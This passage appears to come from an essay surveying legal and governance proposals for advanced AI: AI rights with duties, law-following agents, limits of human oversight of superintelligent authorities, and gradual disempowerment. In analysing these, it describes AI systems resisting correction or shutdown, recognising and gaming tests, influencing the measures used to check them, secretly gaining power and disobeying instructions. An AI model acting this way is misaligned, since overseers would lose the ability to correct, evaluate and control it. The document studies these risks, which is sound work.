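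To reduce this risk, Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. An AI would not be allowed to buy weapons or political influence, or to improve its own abilities without human oversight. It might also have to log how it used its computing power and give regulators copies of its parameters. The penalty for a violation would depend on how much power the AI stood to gain from it, since the violation might not have harmed anyone yet. The proposal does not require anyone to control the AI's goals, but regulators would have to monitor the AI to enforce these duties, and monitoring is part of technical control.

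### Agents built to obey the law

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that the law could impose duties on AI agents without giving them rights. An agent would serve the person it worked for but refuse to break the law for them. The proposal is mainly for high-stakes uses, especially in government, and would start with core parts of criminal and constitutional law. A leader who wants to commit a crime has usually needed willing officials or soldiers, and agents that obeyed every order would remove that need.

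Older proposals for law-abiding machines required programmers to translate statutes into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary because language models can read laws in ordinary language. Giving AI agents their own legal duties could also help where American hacking law holds nobody responsible for what an agent does. A court could find that the agent had broken its duty, and a statute could make the company that ran it pay.

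Salib and Goldstein say their proposal differs from that of O'Keefe and colleagues in why AI agents would obey the law. O'Keefe and colleagues want developers to train agents to be internally motivated to follow it, while Salib and Goldstein would rely on outside incentives such as lawsuits and the loss of money.

An agent that has duties but no property has nothing to lose by breaking the law, so the first approach works only if developers can make their agents obey, which again requires technical control. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face understood their instructions but did not follow them.

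A government could respond by refusing to use any agent until its supplier had shown that the agent followed the law. This form of abstention would still require tests that the agent did not recognise as tests. Law-following AI is therefore most useful when developers can already control their agents and the danger comes from the people giving the orders. It offers much less protection against an agent that disobeys everyone.

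### Can people judge what they cannot follow?

Both proposals need judges and regulators who can tell whether an AI system has broken a rule. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of governance tacitly assume that governors and the governed have roughly comparable cognitive abilities.

Rost tests this on an imagined AI that helps govern people, the reverse of people governing AI. The system is far more capable than any human institution but has a limited public role, such as checking whether states comply with a treaty. People can override it, and its mandate expires unless they renew it. Rost assumes it at least tries to do its job, then assesses the arrangement on six dimensions.

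| Dimension | What it requires | Problem with a superintelligent authority | What a solution would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can assess the reasons for decisions | They could not follow the reasoning even with full access to it | New political theory |
| Non-domination | People can contest decisions | The system could always interfere with them at will | New political theory |
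| Subsidiarity | Authority stays at the lowest level that can use it effectively | Good results encourage people to hand over more powers | Better institutions |
| Institutional resilience | Failures stay contained | Too much depends on one system | Better institutions |
| Accountability | Overseers can get answers and impose penalties | They may be unable to evaluate the answers | Technical progress |
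| Corrigibility | People can correct the system or shut it down | It may be able to resist | Technical progress |

Rost thinks the problems with legitimacy, non-domination, subsidiarity and resilience would arise in any version of the arrangement. Legitimacy, accountability and non-domination would also tend to fail together, because all three would depend on the overseers' ability to evaluate a system far more capable than they are. A central bank, by contrast, can be secretive and still answer to legislators, who can judge its record on inflation and replace its leaders.

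The same difficulty would affect a judge who had to decide whether an AI had defrauded a customer. One reply is that courts can often judge results without following anyone's reasoning, such as whether a customer paid or a vaccine passed its trials. Rost accepts that a good record can support an authority if people can check the record independently, but warns that a far more capable system could influence the measures they use to check it. Courts could therefore handle a missed delivery much better than a hidden flaw in a vaccine.

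Salib and Goldstein can also reply that their proposal is for systems of moderate power, which people may still be able to evaluate. Rost's ratings of existing arrangements give this some support. Rost rated the accountability of the American regulator for AI medical devices as strong, and most of the roughly 1,250 devices it had authorised by early 2025 were narrow systems that its reviewers could still assess. Other AI systems could help people evaluate more capable ones, but people would need to be able to trust the systems helping them.

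Rost also considers whether a framework drawn from democratic theory was bound to rule out a superintelligent authority, and replies that it gives mixed results for existing institutions. So the framework does not rule out everything, but much of the verdict on legitimacy follows from Rost's definition of the imagined system as far more capable than people in almost every relevant way.

### Institutions that no longer need people

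In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe how people could lose their influence without any AI system attacking them. Governments serve people partly because they need taxpayers, workers and soldiers, and companies do so partly because they need employees and customers. As AI takes over this work, institutions have less reason to respond to people, and voting and consumer choice may no longer be enough to make them do so. Changes in the economy, politics and culture would reinforce one another until people could no longer reverse them.

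Law-following agents would not prevent this, because they could obey every law while the people who were supposed to make those laws lost influence. AI rights might speed it up, because AI systems would own property and earn income, and a government could come to depend on them for its taxes. The example of the lawyer and the accountant also does not show that people would earn enough to live on. Horses could still do useful work after cars and tractors arrived, but for most of them the work no longer covered the cost of their feed.

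Salib and Goldstein accept that people are not guaranteed to prosper, but argue that human work could stay valuable for a long time. If AI made most goods cheap, the slower work that people still did could even become a larger part of the economy. Their proposed ban on buying political influence would also help. A government could go further by taxing AI systems' income and sharing the money with people, or by allowing only people to serve as judges.

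These measures are reasonable, but people would have to pass them while they still had enough power to do so and to defend them. Kulveit and colleagues argue from incentives and do not show that this process is far along. Rich countries still raise about half of their tax revenue from personal income taxes and social security contributions, most of which come from human work.

### The five questions

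1. Whose conduct does the lever act on? Rights and duties act on the AI system, but rights also restrain the people who would otherwise shut it down. Either way, the law would have to decide which copies count as the same system.

2. What must the AI or its developer be able to do? Under the rights proposal, the AI must be able to plan ahead and must have something to lose. Under the law-following proposal, the developer must be able to build an agent that obeys.

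3. What must the state be able to see? It must know which system made a contract and what that system owns. It must also be able to tell whether the system is secretly gaining power, which gets harder as the system becomes more capable than the people watching it.

4. Does the lever act before harm becomes irreversible? Both proposals are meant to prevent a conflict from starting. But if people gave rights to a system that later outgrew its need for them, they might be unable to take those rights back.

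5. What happens if the system works against its operator? Rights are meant for this case, but they only give the system a reason to keep the peace while trade pays, and no one gains a new way to stop it. A legal duty to obey would do little, since the developer would already have failed to build a system that obeys.
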